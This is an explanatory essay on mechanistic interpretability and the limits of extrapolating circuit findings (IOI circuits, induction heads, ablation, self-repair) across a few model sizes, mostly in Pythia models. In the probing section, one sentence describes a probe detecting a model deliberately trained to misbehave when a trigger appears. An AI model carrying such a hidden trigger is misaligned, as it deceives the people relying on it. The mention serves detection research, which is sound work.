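# Inferring how internal mechanisms change with scale from a few model sizes

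## The inference from a few model sizes to larger ones

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Mechanistic interpretability studies which internal parts of the network produce its predictions and what each part contributes. Most of this research uses small models because they need less compute and have fewer parts to examine, but the models in wide use are far larger. Researchers therefore often measure a single mechanism in perhaps three to seven models of increasing size, see whether the measurement rises or falls, and draw a conclusion about a model ten or more times larger than any they measured.

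Whether the conclusion is sound depends on how much the researcher concludes and on several assumptions that are easy to leave unstated.

### The parts of a model

A model's size is its number of parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. The parameters stay fixed after training. Activations are the numbers the model computes while processing a text, and they differ from text to text.

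Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer is a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). An attention head moves information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and it "attends" to the positions it draws on. The MLP transforms the information at each position separately, and often retrieves facts. Heads and MLPs add their output to a running total that passes up through the layers, so researchers can ask what a single head contributed. GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model from OpenAI, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads. Models with several billion parameters can have more than a thousand.

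### Why there are so few sizes

To compare sizes fairly, researchers want a model family, meaning several models from one developer with a similar design and training recipe. Few families come in many sizes. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) describe a family they built for this kind of research, with eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. By their count, GPT-2 comes in four sizes, T5 and BLOOM in five, GPT-Neo in six and OPT in nine. Using every model in one of these families therefore gives fewer than ten data points, and many studies use fewer still. For example, Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, used three sizes of Pythia and three of Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

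Training more models is expensive, especially large ones. If the amount of training text grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the compute required grows with the square of model size. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Small-Scale Experiments* that one training run at 1 billion parameters then takes as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million, or 1,024 runs at 34 million. The largest model in a series can easily take more compute than all the others combined, and it is also the closest in size to the models the researcher wants to know about.

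Pythia provides 154 checkpoints for each model, which are copies saved partway through training. They show how a mechanism develops over time, but they don't add new sizes or show how the results would differ with another random seed. The seed sets a model's initial parameters and usually the order of its training text, so two seeds give different models even when the size and recipe are the same. The original Pythia suite has one run per size. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine more seeds at each of five sizes, but only up to 410 million parameters, because larger models required too much computation.

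Analysing a model's internal mechanisms takes researcher time and slow iteration as well as computing, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field. Studies often leave out their largest models for practical reasons. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues skipped the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models at the most demanding stage because of the computing required. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) did not test switching off attention heads in a 6.9-billion-parameter model, because that needed about 55 gigabytes of memory and the machine had 45. According to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), inspecting heads one by one becomes infeasible at 70 billion parameters and above, and it remains an open question how reliable the automated substitutes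 are on the largest models.

### How researchers measure a mechanism

Much of this work uses a single test case, indirect object identification (IOI), from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). In a typical test sentence, Mary and John go to a shop together, and the text breaks off at "John gave a drink to". The model should continue with "Mary". A model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. The logit difference is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", so it is positive when the model scores the right name higher. Over 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name. The right name scored higher in 99.3% of the sentences.

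To find out which parts of the model produce this preference, researchers interfere with them. Ablation means removing or overwriting a component's output to see how much the behaviour suffers. The simplest version sets the output to zero, but Wang and colleagues got noisy results that way, perhaps because later components rely on the output having its usual average. They therefore replaced each output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This keeps the grammar and removes the information about which name occurs twice. Activation patching is a close relative: the researcher overwrites a component's activations with those from a run on a different sentence, for example one in which Mary does the giving. In either case the effect of a set of components S is

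effect of S = M(normal run) − M(run with S overwritten),

where M is a measure of performance such as the logit difference. If overwriting one head cuts the logit difference from 3.5 to 1.4, the effect is 2.1, or 60% of the original.

A circuit is a small subset of a model's components and connections that suffices for most of its behaviour on one task. Researchers test sufficiency by ablating everything outside the circuit and checking whether the behaviour survives. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads for IOI in GPT-2 small. Some of the heads detect that a name has appeared twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a last group, the name mover heads, copies the remaining name to the output. This account is good but incomplete, which is usual for circuits. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in behaviour.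 When Wang and colleagues ablated the name mover heads, other heads that do not normally copy the name unexpectedly began to do so. Ablation can therefore understate how much a component was contributing, which matters for any comparison between models.

Induction heads are the other standard example. If "Ada Lovelace" appears in a text and "Ada" appears again later, an induction head attends to the earlier "Lovelace" and makes "Lovelace" more likely to come next. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) define these heads by two properties, which they test on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head attends to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current one (prefix matching), and its output raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying). In the small models where they had fully worked out the computation, an induction head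 depends on a head in an earlier layer that passes information about each token to the next position.

Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour because reading the computation off the parameters is much harder in large models with MLPs. They also saw evidence that GPT-2 produces the same behaviour through a different mechanism, which uses the positions of tokens. So two heads can meet the definition while computing their output differently.

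A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations, such as whether a sentence is true. Its usual score is the AUROC, which is the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Barez and colleagues describe a probe with an AUROC above 0.99 on a model whose developers had trained it to misbehave whenever a trigger appeared in its input. A score that high shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

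### Four claims a trend can support

Researchers use trends across sizes to support claims of quite different ambition:

1. The mechanism exists at every size.
2. It gets stronger or weaker as models grow.
3. It follows a particular curve.
4. It will have a particular value in a larger model.

Each claim needs more support than the one before it. To claim that a mechanism exists at every size, a researcher has to find it in each model studied and have some reason to expect it in the next. Olsson and colleagues had a good case for such a claim. They examined six full-scale models from 13 million to 13 billion parameters, along with much smaller ones, and found induction heads in every model with more than one layer.

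"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" proposes that induction heads produce most of in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it has more earlier text to draw on. Ablations supported this directly in the small models. The paper has no complete set of ablations for the full-scale models, and it argues partly from continuity. The measurements looked alike at every size, so the simplest explanation was that the mechanism was the same. The paper treats this argument as no more than an analogy and advises caution about extrapolating over many orders of magnitude. That assessment seems right, because similar measurements at every size are decent evidence that the heads are present but much weaker evidence about how much they contribute to in-context learning.

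A claim about the direction of change also needs a measure that can be meaningfully compared across models. Tigges and colleagues make such a claim when they report that larger models have larger circuits. A claim that the numbers follow a particular curve needs enough model sizes, spaced far enough apart, to distinguish that curve from others. Forecasting a value requires all of this plus an error estimate that holds outside the measured range. Attempts to fit scaling laws to probe accuracy aim to make such forecasts.

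Training loss, the error that a model makes in predicting text, is much better understood than any circuit, but it is still hard to forecast. Lourie and colleagues compared independent curve fits to training loss, each from 128 runs at 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. The fits agreed well near the data but diverged further from it, because extrapolation magnified small sampling errors. Studies of mechanisms often have only one run per size.

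A laboratory deciding whether to try a monitoring technique from small models on its next large one probably needs only evidence that the mechanism exists at every size. If it plans to rely on the technique to catch a stated share of cases, it needs a forecast of how the mechanism will change at the larger size.

### Six premises

Suppose a researcher has three models, with 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion parameters. In each, the researcher finds the head whose ablation most reduces the logit difference on the IOI task. Ablating it removes 60%, 42% and 30% of the logit difference, respectively. These numbers lie close to a power law, y = a·x^b, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Here b is about −0.15, so each tenfold increase in size multiplies the share by about 0.71. The researcher predicts 21% for a model with 100 billion parameters and concludes that in large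 models no single head matters much for the task.

The prediction rests on six premises:

1. The researcher measured the same mechanism at each size.
2. The measure means the same thing at each size.
3. Size is what differs between the models.
4. The trend exceeds the variation between training runs.
5. The fitted curve is the right one.
6. The curve continues past the largest model measured.

The 21% figure depends on all six, whereas the claim that the mechanism exists at every size requires little more than identifying it correctly in each model and having some confidence that it persists.

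The line from 60% to 30% describes a trend only if both figures measure the same mechanism. Perhaps the top head in the smallest model copies "Mary" to the output, while the top head in the largest steers attention away from "John". Both heads would matter for the task, but the line wouldn't show how either one changes with scale. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found a similar difference among models with about 1 billion parameters, which rely on different heads for IOI and even on different types of attention pattern.

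The same measurement may not mean the same thing at every model size. Suppose instead that the top head does an equal share of the work in all three models, but the largest has spare heads that take over when it is removed. The fall from 60% to 30% would then reflect growing redundancy. In *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how heads handle ambiguous words, ablating heads did about 30 times more damage in a 14-million-parameter model than in one with 410 million. The larger model has 16 times as many heads, and overlap between their functions is one possible explanation. A measure can also stay flat while the models change. Olsson and colleagues scored in-context learning by comparing the loss at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text, and got nearly the same score for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion parameters. The larger models were better throughout, but they gained most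 of their advantage in the first ten tokens, which the score doesn't cover.

The inference assumes that the three models differ only in size, but the largest might come from another developer or have been trained on more text. Models of similar size can differ considerably. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that two heads carry the induction behaviour in OLMo 1B, four in OLMoE 1B-7B and six or more in Pythia 1B. With differences that large at one size, three models of mixed origin could show a trend by chance. Using a single family helps, though parameter count can still be a poor guide to a model's internal layout. Biderman and colleagues' figures for Pythia imply 384 heads in the 410-million-parameter model and only 128 in the 1-billion-parameter model, which has fewer layers and half as many heads in each.

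With only one training run per model size, the trend could be noise. If a second run gave 41% for the smallest model and 44% for the largest, the trend would disappear. Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy at a given size was mostly consistent across ten seeds, which is fairly reassuring for overall performance. But two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters were outliers, and a researcher with only one of those two runs could not have known it was an outlier. Runs with similar accuracy also agreed only moderately on individual answers, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, which suggests that models with similar scores can differ in what they learned.

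A straight line, with the percentage plotted against the logarithm of size, fits all three measurements to within two percentage points. It gives 14% at 100 billion parameters, where the power law gives 21%. The line must fail at some size, because it is below zero at a trillion parameters, but three measurements with a few percentage points of noise cannot show that it fails before 100 billion.

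The extrapolation assumes that the power law has no break above the measured sizes. The law could fit exactly from 100 million to 10 billion parameters and still fail for larger models. For example, models above 40 billion parameters might solve the task by a different mechanism, in which one head accounts for 70% of the effect, and none of the three measurements would reveal this. Olsson and colleagues raise a similar possibility for induction heads. Larger models have more heads, so they can form combinations of heads that small models cannot, and above some size these combinations might account for more of in-context learning than induction heads do. Olsson and colleagues found no sign of such a change, but their largest model had 13 billion parameters.

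## What counts as the same mechanism at different sizes

To say that a mechanism weakens as models grow, a researcher has to find the same mechanism in each model. Papers usually identify an attention head by its layer and its number within the layer, so (4, 6) is head 6 of layer 4. These labels are useful only within one trained model. A layer adds its heads' outputs, so the order of the heads makes no difference. There is no reason to expect head 1 of a layer to do the same job in two models, even if they share a design and training data, as the cognitive scientist Sean Trott argues in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025).

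In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott imagines a researcher who finds two heads in layer 4 of Pythia-14M that attach adjectives to their nouns. If someone trained the model again from another seed, different heads would probably do this. Layer and head numbers are even less useful for matching heads between model sizes. Pythia-160M has 12 layers of 12 heads and Pythia-1.4B has 24 layers of 16, so layer 4 is a third of the way through the first model and a sixth of the way through the second.

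### Five kinds of correspondence

Neuroscientists have a similar problem, because no two brains are identical. They match cells across animals by function, gene expression, timing and connections. Trott proposes five comparable "axes of correspondence" for components of language models:

- Functional: the components do the same job. For example, each model has heads that copy the right name in the IOI task.
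- Developmental: they appear at a similar point in training, such as after 2 billion tokens.
- Positional: they occupy a similar place, which can be absolute (layer 3 in every model) or relative (halfway through each model).
- Relational: they interact with other components in the same way. An induction head, for instance, uses information from a head in an earlier layer that attends to the preceding token.
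- Configurational: they have a similar geometry. Heads with a certain job might always occupy the same region of the space of possible weights.

Trott counts induction heads as matching across models on the first four axes, and knows of no study that has tested the fifth. Other components may match on only some axes. In Trott's experiment, heads that attend to the preceding token were much more consistent in when they appeared than in where they appeared.

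Trott agrees that components in two models must at least do the same thing to count as the same mechanism, and that this is probably the only strictly necessary criterion. The other axes add useful information, such as whether two circuits that do the same job form at different times. This is especially useful if the delay goes with some other difference between the models. Agreement on several axes also makes the functional match less likely to be a coincidence of the test.

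This reply seems right for the claim that a mechanism exists at every size, but a claim about a trend needs more than a functional match. If a larger model does the same job in a different way, measurements from smaller models provide little evidence about its mechanism.

### One circuit across the Pythia family

In 2024, Tigges and colleagues followed circuits across model size and training time. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints spanning 300 billion tokens of training. The four tasks were IOI, choosing "he" or "she" for a named person, completing "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, and matching a verb to its subject.

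Testing each connection in a model separately takes longer when there are more connections, so Tigges and colleagues used a form of edge attribution patching. This method uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, and it needs the same number of passes through the model at any size. They ranked the connections by this estimate and looked for the smallest top-ranked set that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

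The heads that these tasks depend on appeared at similar token counts in models of different sizes. Most models formed induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens, and name mover heads between 2 and 8 billion. This is good evidence of developmental correspondence, but something other than a shared mechanism could explain it. Pythia models share their training text, and Tigges and colleagues suggest that models learn the most frequently useful patterns first. Models of different sizes might therefore learn the same pattern at the same time but use different mechanisms for it.

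A more demanding test concerned the algorithm, and they ran it only on IOI. In Pythia-160M they found the three steps known from GPT-2 small, with induction heads detecting the repeated name. The last step, which settles the answer, involves name movers and also copy suppression heads, which lower the score of names that have already appeared. For each step they computed

share explained = effect of heads of the expected types ÷ effect of all heads that feed the step.

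The effects are absolute changes in the logit difference. A head counted as a name mover or copy suppression head if it scored above 10% on a test of that behaviour. Pythia-70M never learned the task, but in every model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters the shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. They also stayed level during training once the circuit had formed.

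So the broad algorithm recurs over a 17-fold range of sizes, though with some differences. The larger models also use duplicate-token heads, which attend to earlier copies of the current token, but Pythia-160M does not. In GPT-2 small, copy suppression heads hurt performance because they lower the score of the right name. In Pythia they help, because they mostly lower the score of the wrong name, which appears twice. The heads have the same function in both models if we describe them by their effect on repeated words, but opposite functions if we describe them by their effect on the task. A chart of their contribution to IOI would show a change of sign.

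Heads also changed roles during training. In Pythia-160M, head (4, 6) became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Head (5, 9) was the main successor head, a type that raises the score of the next item in a series such as numbers or months. It lost this behaviour late in training, just as head (11, 0) was gaining more of it. Performance held steady throughout. Someone who followed only head (4, 6) would have concluded that the mechanism had disappeared, even though the same algorithm was running on other heads.

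Tigges and colleagues note that they studied only one model family, on tasks simple enough for small models. They think it very possible that harder tasks, which allow more ways to reach the answer, would show different trends. Nearly all the models ended training with about the same performance on all four tasks, so extra size had little left to improve. A new algorithm is most likely for abilities that only large models have, and no study of small models can include those. The models may also use other routes on the tasks studied, since when the identified heads explain 55% of a step's effect, almost half comes from heads with no identified role.

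### How the evidence changes with size

Confidence that two models share a mechanism can also decline with size because the tests become weaker. Olsson and colleagues made this explicit for induction heads by grading their evidence separately for small attention-only models, small models with MLPs, and large models. They also distinguished the claim that induction heads produce some in-context learning from the claim that they produce most of it.

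| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They produce some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They produce most in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The evidence graded as causal comes mainly from ablation. For large models, much of the evidence is that induction heads form between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, and in-context learning improves sharply in the same window. Olsson and colleagues had as few as 15 checkpoints for large models, which makes this overlap less surprising. The two changes might also have a common cause, if models learn at that point to combine heads from different layers in general, which would produce induction heads along with other mechanisms.

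Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture so that a head could match on the token before the one it attends to, without help from an earlier layer. One-layer models, which normally show little in-context learning, then acquired it, and deeper models acquired it sooner. They graded this experiment as medium evidence for small models and weak evidence for large ones, where the change made less difference.

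Even heads that meet the same functional definition can do different things. Olsson and colleagues describe several heads in a 13-billion-parameter model that all meet their definition of an induction head. One copies repeated text literally and scores 0.89 for copying. Another scores only 0.20, and when a sentence appears in English, French and German, it attends to the word in the earlier version that corresponds to the next word of the translation. A count of induction heads would include both, so if the small models contain only literal copiers, the count could stay steady across sizes even though what the heads do changes a lot.

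### Different circuits, one mechanism

Researchers who find different circuits in two models often infer that the mechanisms differ. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this inference within single models. In their copying task, the model sees six random words, then ten unrelated words, then the first five of the six again, and should produce the sixth. They drew the words from four frequency bands and added a mixed control condition. The copying rule is the same for rare and common words, so any difference between the circuits should come from something other than the task.

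Researchers extracted three circuits per condition from each of five Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for a total of 75 circuits. Their method removes connections one at a time and keeps only those whose removal noticeably changes the output. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from different bands shared on average 37% of their combined connections. Two circuits from the same band shared only 39%, so most of the variation came from the extraction procedure.

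Bayat Makou and colleagues then asked whether the connections found in only one band did anything special for that band. They started from the core that appeared in all five conditions, added one band's own connections, and measured

transfer efficiency = average gain in accuracy on the other conditions ÷ gain in accuracy on the band's own words.

Specialized connections would give a value near 0 and generic ones a value near 1. In Pythia-1.4B, accuracy rose by 76 percentage points on the band's own words and by 73 on the others, giving an efficiency of 0.97. The lowest value for any model was 0.81, in Pythia-70M, which does the task poorly anyway. Swapping internal activations between rare-word and common-word inputs gave a similar result. In models with 160 million or more parameters, the output followed the swapped-in activations at least 94% of the time.

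To check that the test could detect two mechanisms when both were present, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the text after one cue and to answer from a memorized table after another. Ablation confirmed that six of these models used attention heads for copying and MLPs for the table. In those six, the two circuits shared only 21% of their connections, and transfer efficiency was about −0.06.

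Two different circuits can implement the same mechanism, and they become easier to mistake for two mechanisms as models grow. The share of a circuit's connections that appeared in all five conditions fell from 74% in the smallest Pythia model to 27% in the largest, but transfer efficiency was lowest in the smallest model and highest in the largest. The transfer result is evidence against concluding, from connections alone, that larger models develop more specialized circuits for rare and common words. A likely explanation is that larger models have more interchangeable routes to the same result, and the extraction method picks among them almost arbitrarily.

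The result comes from one model family and mainly one task, though a smaller replication on subject-verb agreement also found broad transfer. The transfer test also needs both circuits to be in the same model, which is a more serious problem for comparing sizes. Nobody can run a circuit from Pythia-160M inside Pythia-1.4B, because no map exists between their connections. To compare sizes, researchers have to write down the steps of the algorithm and test each model for them, roughly as Tigges and colleagues did.

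### One circuit, several mechanisms

The opposite error, mistaking two mechanisms for one, is also possible. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) studied two tasks in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, addition and remembering which object is in which box. They extracted a circuit for each task and another for a mixture of the two. They scored each circuit for faithfulness, where 1 means that it matches the full model and 0 means that it does no better than a fully ablated one. The addition circuit scored −0.17 on the boxes and the box circuit 0.12 on addition, so the model handles the tasks differently. Yet the mixed circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, as well as or better than the circuits made for each task. A high score, such as the 80% threshold that Tigges and colleagues used, therefore doesn't show that a circuit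 contains only one mechanism.

The same mixture can go unnoticed within a single task. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four standard tasks, for example IOI with three people instead of two, and checked whether a circuit from one variant worked on another. Of 136 pairs of variants across three models, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither. The one-way cases are weak evidence for separate mechanisms, because Bayat Makou and colleagues also saw one-way transfer and traced it to larger circuits that contained most of the smaller ones. The seven complete failures are stronger evidence, and four of them are on IOI, with at least one in each model.

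IOI circuits may also differ in ways that a list of heads would not show. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for each sentence and found that the circuits formed distinct clusters. In GPT-2 small the clusters depended on the order of the names, and in Pythia-160M they depended on smaller changes in wording. The same heads received systematically different information about which name to choose from one cluster to another. Both models have name movers, but how information about the right name reaches those heads depends on the sentence, and in a different way for each model.

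Averaging a circuit over many sentences can produce a smooth trend across model sizes even when the mechanisms do not change. Suppose a small model handles 80% of the test sentences by one mechanism and 20% by another, and these proportions gradually reverse in larger models. The averaged circuit would show the first mechanism weakening, even if it works exactly as before on the sentences where the model still uses it.

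### The same function by a different algorithm

Finally, a larger model might do the same job as a smaller one, equally well, by a different algorithm. The alternative induction mechanism that Olsson and colleagues saw in GPT-2 illustrates how the algorithms could differ. When "Ada" recurs after "Ada Lovelace", the usual induction head attends to a token that an earlier head has marked as following "Ada". In the alternative mechanism, the earlier head attends from the second "Ada" to the first and copies the first one's position in the text. The induction head then moves that position forward by one and attends to the token there.

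Both versions predict "Lovelace", so they match on the functional axis. They differ on the relational axis because the earlier head has a different role in each. Both models can still be said to have induction heads, but a curve showing how much induction depends on heads that attend to the preceding token would be misleading, since only one version needs those heads. This difference comes from design rather than size, because the second version requires a model that adds positional information to its running total, and many models don't.

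Size does seem to matter in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), which compares two models on completing patterns of the form ABA or ABB. One has 2 layers and 0.5 million parameters, and the other has 12 layers and 86 million. A symbolic mechanism works with the abstract pattern regardless of the particular tokens, and the paper measures its presence by a "flip rate". When accuracy levelled off, the flip rate was 96% in the small model and 0% in the large one. The large model had learned the task much sooner by a statistical route, and its flip rate rose only after about 6.5 times as much training.

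When each model had mastered the task, the two performed the same function using different mechanisms. A researcher who compared them at that point would report that the symbolic mechanism vanishes with scale, but would find it in both models much later in training. The effect also depends on the task, because the larger model showed no such delay with vocabularies of 500 tokens or more, and two very small models are weak evidence for a general rule. Still, the example shows that researchers who measure each model only once can mistake a delayed mechanism for a missing one. It also goes against the natural expectation that small models rely on surface statistics and larger ones discover the abstract rule.

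It can be hard to tell whether two algorithms are really different. Zhong and colleagues (2023) argued that models can solve even simple tasks in qualitatively different ways, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) replied that some of these apparent differences are one algorithm written in different weights. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026), which cites both papers, describes two algorithms that may agree on lists of the length used in training, though only one also works on longer lists. This result suggests testing models on inputs chosen to separate the candidate algorithms. If two models agree on ordinary inputs but diverge on these, they should not be plotted on the same curve.

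Agreement on such inputs is a reason to group the models under one mechanism, especially if ablation shows the same steps in each, but it doesn't prove that their algorithms are the same. When a larger model fails one of these tests, the curve for that mechanism should end at the next smaller size, even if accuracy continues smoothly.

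## Measuring circuit strength and localization across sizes

To compare what seems to be the same circuit in several models, a researcher has to measure it in each one. Measures of strength describe how much a behaviour depends on a component or circuit, and measures of localization describe how few components account for the behaviour and how deep in the model they are. Larger models have more heads, layers and connections, so every measure depends on some assumption about what counts as equal in models of different sizes. Two reasonable measures can therefore give opposite trends from the same experiment.

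### Measures of strength

The most direct measure is how much ablating a head lowers the logit difference (LD), either in logits or as a share of the baseline LD (the LD without ablation). Raw drops are comparable across models only if a one-logit change means the same thing in every model. Shares don't depend on this, but they are reliable only if every model does the task reasonably well, because a small baseline turns small changes into large percentages.

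In Venkatesh's data, the effect of ablating the most important head for IOI grows with model size when measured as the absolute drop in logit difference, but shows no clear trend as a share of the baseline. In Pythia models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, ablating the head with the largest effect lowered the logit difference by 0.108, 0.231 and 0.250, from baselines of 0.290, 0.408 and 0.546. These drops are 37%, 57% and 46% of the baseline.

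Faithfulness measures how much of the behaviour is left when the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) ÷ (m(full model) − m(nothing)).

Here m is a performance measure such as the logit difference, and "nothing" is the model with every component ablated. Some papers skip the subtraction and report the circuit's logit difference as a percentage of the full model's. A score above 1 is no better than a score of 1. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), which studies sentences that invite a wrong first reading, one circuit scored 0.20 and another 3.48. The second circuit had a much larger logit difference than the full model, presumably because the ablation removed components that normally reduce that difference.

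Faithfulness also depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) retests the IOI circuit by overwriting single connections instead of whole components, and argues that such choices can lead researchers to infer different algorithms. Comparing faithfulness across sizes assumes that the ablation is equally disruptive in each model, which is doubtful because keeping a 26-head circuit means ablating 118 heads in GPT-2 small and almost a thousand in Pythia-6.9B.

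### Measures of localization

Researchers can measure a circuit's size by counting its nodes, usually attention heads and MLPs, or its edges, the connections between them. The number of possible edges grows faster than the number of nodes. A model with 1,024 heads has 2.7 times as many heads as a model with 384, but about 7 times as many possible connections between them.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, instead kept a fixed share of components, such as the 10% with the highest estimated effect on each input. This allows comparison between models with 234 and 1,188 components, but relative circuit size can't show a trend because the researchers chose it in advance. The circuit also depends on the method of estimating effects. Circuits that two methods found for the same task shared only 23% of their combined components, whereas circuits that one method found for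 different tasks shared 56%.

Heads-to-80% is the number of heads a researcher must ablate, starting with the most important, to eliminate 80% of task performance. It counts all heads equally, though their capacity differs between models. A head in Pythia-410M works with 64 numbers per token, while one in Pythia-1B works with 256.

The measure also needs a meaningful order of importance, which can be hard to get. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* studies a 51-million-parameter model in which four heads retrieve a code word from earlier in the text. Ablating them one at a time lowered accuracy by 1, 4, 7 and 25 percentage points, or 37 in total. Ablating all four together lowered it by 69 points, from 84% to 15%. A ranking based on single ablations would badly underrate the first three heads.

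*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and Yang, 2025) found that Llama 3 models contain several small sub-circuits that each suffice for a task, and that a head's role depends on the other heads. Removing the most damaging head at each step therefore finds one set of heads whose removal causes 80% damage, but not necessarily the smallest set.

Researchers report a circuit's depth as its peak layer, the layer of the most important head, or as that layer's relative depth, its position as a fraction of the model's layers. Venkatesh's top IOI heads in Pythia were in layers 8, 12 and 16 of models with 12, 24 and 32 layers. The paper describes this as a progressive shift deeper into the model, but the relative depths are 0.67, 0.50 and 0.50, so the top head moved towards the middle. Absolute depth is the better measure if a mechanism needs a fixed number of earlier steps, and relative depth is better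 if larger models stretch the same sequence over more layers. The peak layer also gives little information about a circuit that is spread out. The five most important heads in Pythia-1.4B were in layers 12, 10, 0, 23 and 15, which span the whole depth of the model.

### Self-repair

Ablation scores have a further problem, because the rest of the model responds to the damage. In self-repair, other components change their output after an ablation and make up part of the loss, as some heads do in GPT-2 small when researchers remove the name movers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure this by comparing two quantities. A head's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit of the correct token, with all later components held fixed. Its total effect also includes the response of those later components. Then

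self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) ablated whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model while it recalled facts. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the model, where self-repair was strongest, later components restored about 70% of the lost logits. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair after ablating single heads in several model families on ordinary text. The amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the drop caused by the ablation. Part of this self-repair occurs because a transformer rescales its running total before computing logits. Removing a head usually makes that total smaller, so the rescaling amplifies whatever remains.

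Much of the rest may not be repair either. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that components which seem to compensate for an ablated one were already opposing it before the ablation. Suppose one neuron adds 1 logit to the right answer and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.6. Ablating the first neuron also removes that subtraction, so the right answer loses a net 0.4 logits.

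They tested 81 later components in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as the models judged whether statements were true or false. Like the second neuron, 52 of these components showed opposition that shrank roughly in proportion to the signal removed. The amount of signal an ablation removes therefore matters, and it depends on whether the researcher sets the output to zero, replaces it with an average, or replaces it with the output from another input. It also depends on the data, so the same method can remove different amounts in different models.

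Self-repair can distort a trend across model sizes only if it varies with size. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, tested whether it does on IOI in six Pythia models. They ablated heads that copy the right name until they had removed about 0.8 logits of direct effect in each model, then measured how far the logit difference actually fell.

| Pythia model | Direct effect removed | Fall in logit difference | Share of damage that reached the output |
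|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | −8% |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −28% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | −4% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 54% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 68% |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 68% |

The three smaller models recovered slightly more than the full loss. A researcher who looked only at ablation scores would conclude that these heads are useless in small models and important in larger ones, even though the heads' direct contributions were about the same. Heads-to-80% could fall with size for the same reason, even if the circuit were equally concentrated at every size.

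Copy suppression heads account for part of the difference. They subtracted about 1.1 logits in the 410-million-parameter model but only 0.2 in the 12-billion-parameter model, so the smaller model had more suppression to lose.

This trend may seem surprising, since larger models have more spare heads. Larger models still have backups. When Gupta and colleagues stopped the responding heads in the 12-billion-parameter model from changing their output, the damage grew by another 0.3 logits. The net response was still small, perhaps because changes in many heads cancelled out.

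In a second family, OPT, they damaged the heads by reducing the precision of their weights. The share of damage that reached the output was 41% at 125 million parameters and 98% at 6.7 billion. All this evidence comes from one task, with one training run per size. Self-repair probably also differs between mechanisms. Rushing and Nanda's informal impression is that there is little of it for induction heads. Reporting direct effects next to ablation scores would at least show when a trend comes from the model's response to ablation.

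### Venkatesh's comparison of two families

Many researchers expect circuits to spread out as models grow, which would make the circuits harder to analyse. Venkatesh argues that the design of the attention mechanism affects how spread out circuits are more than model size does.

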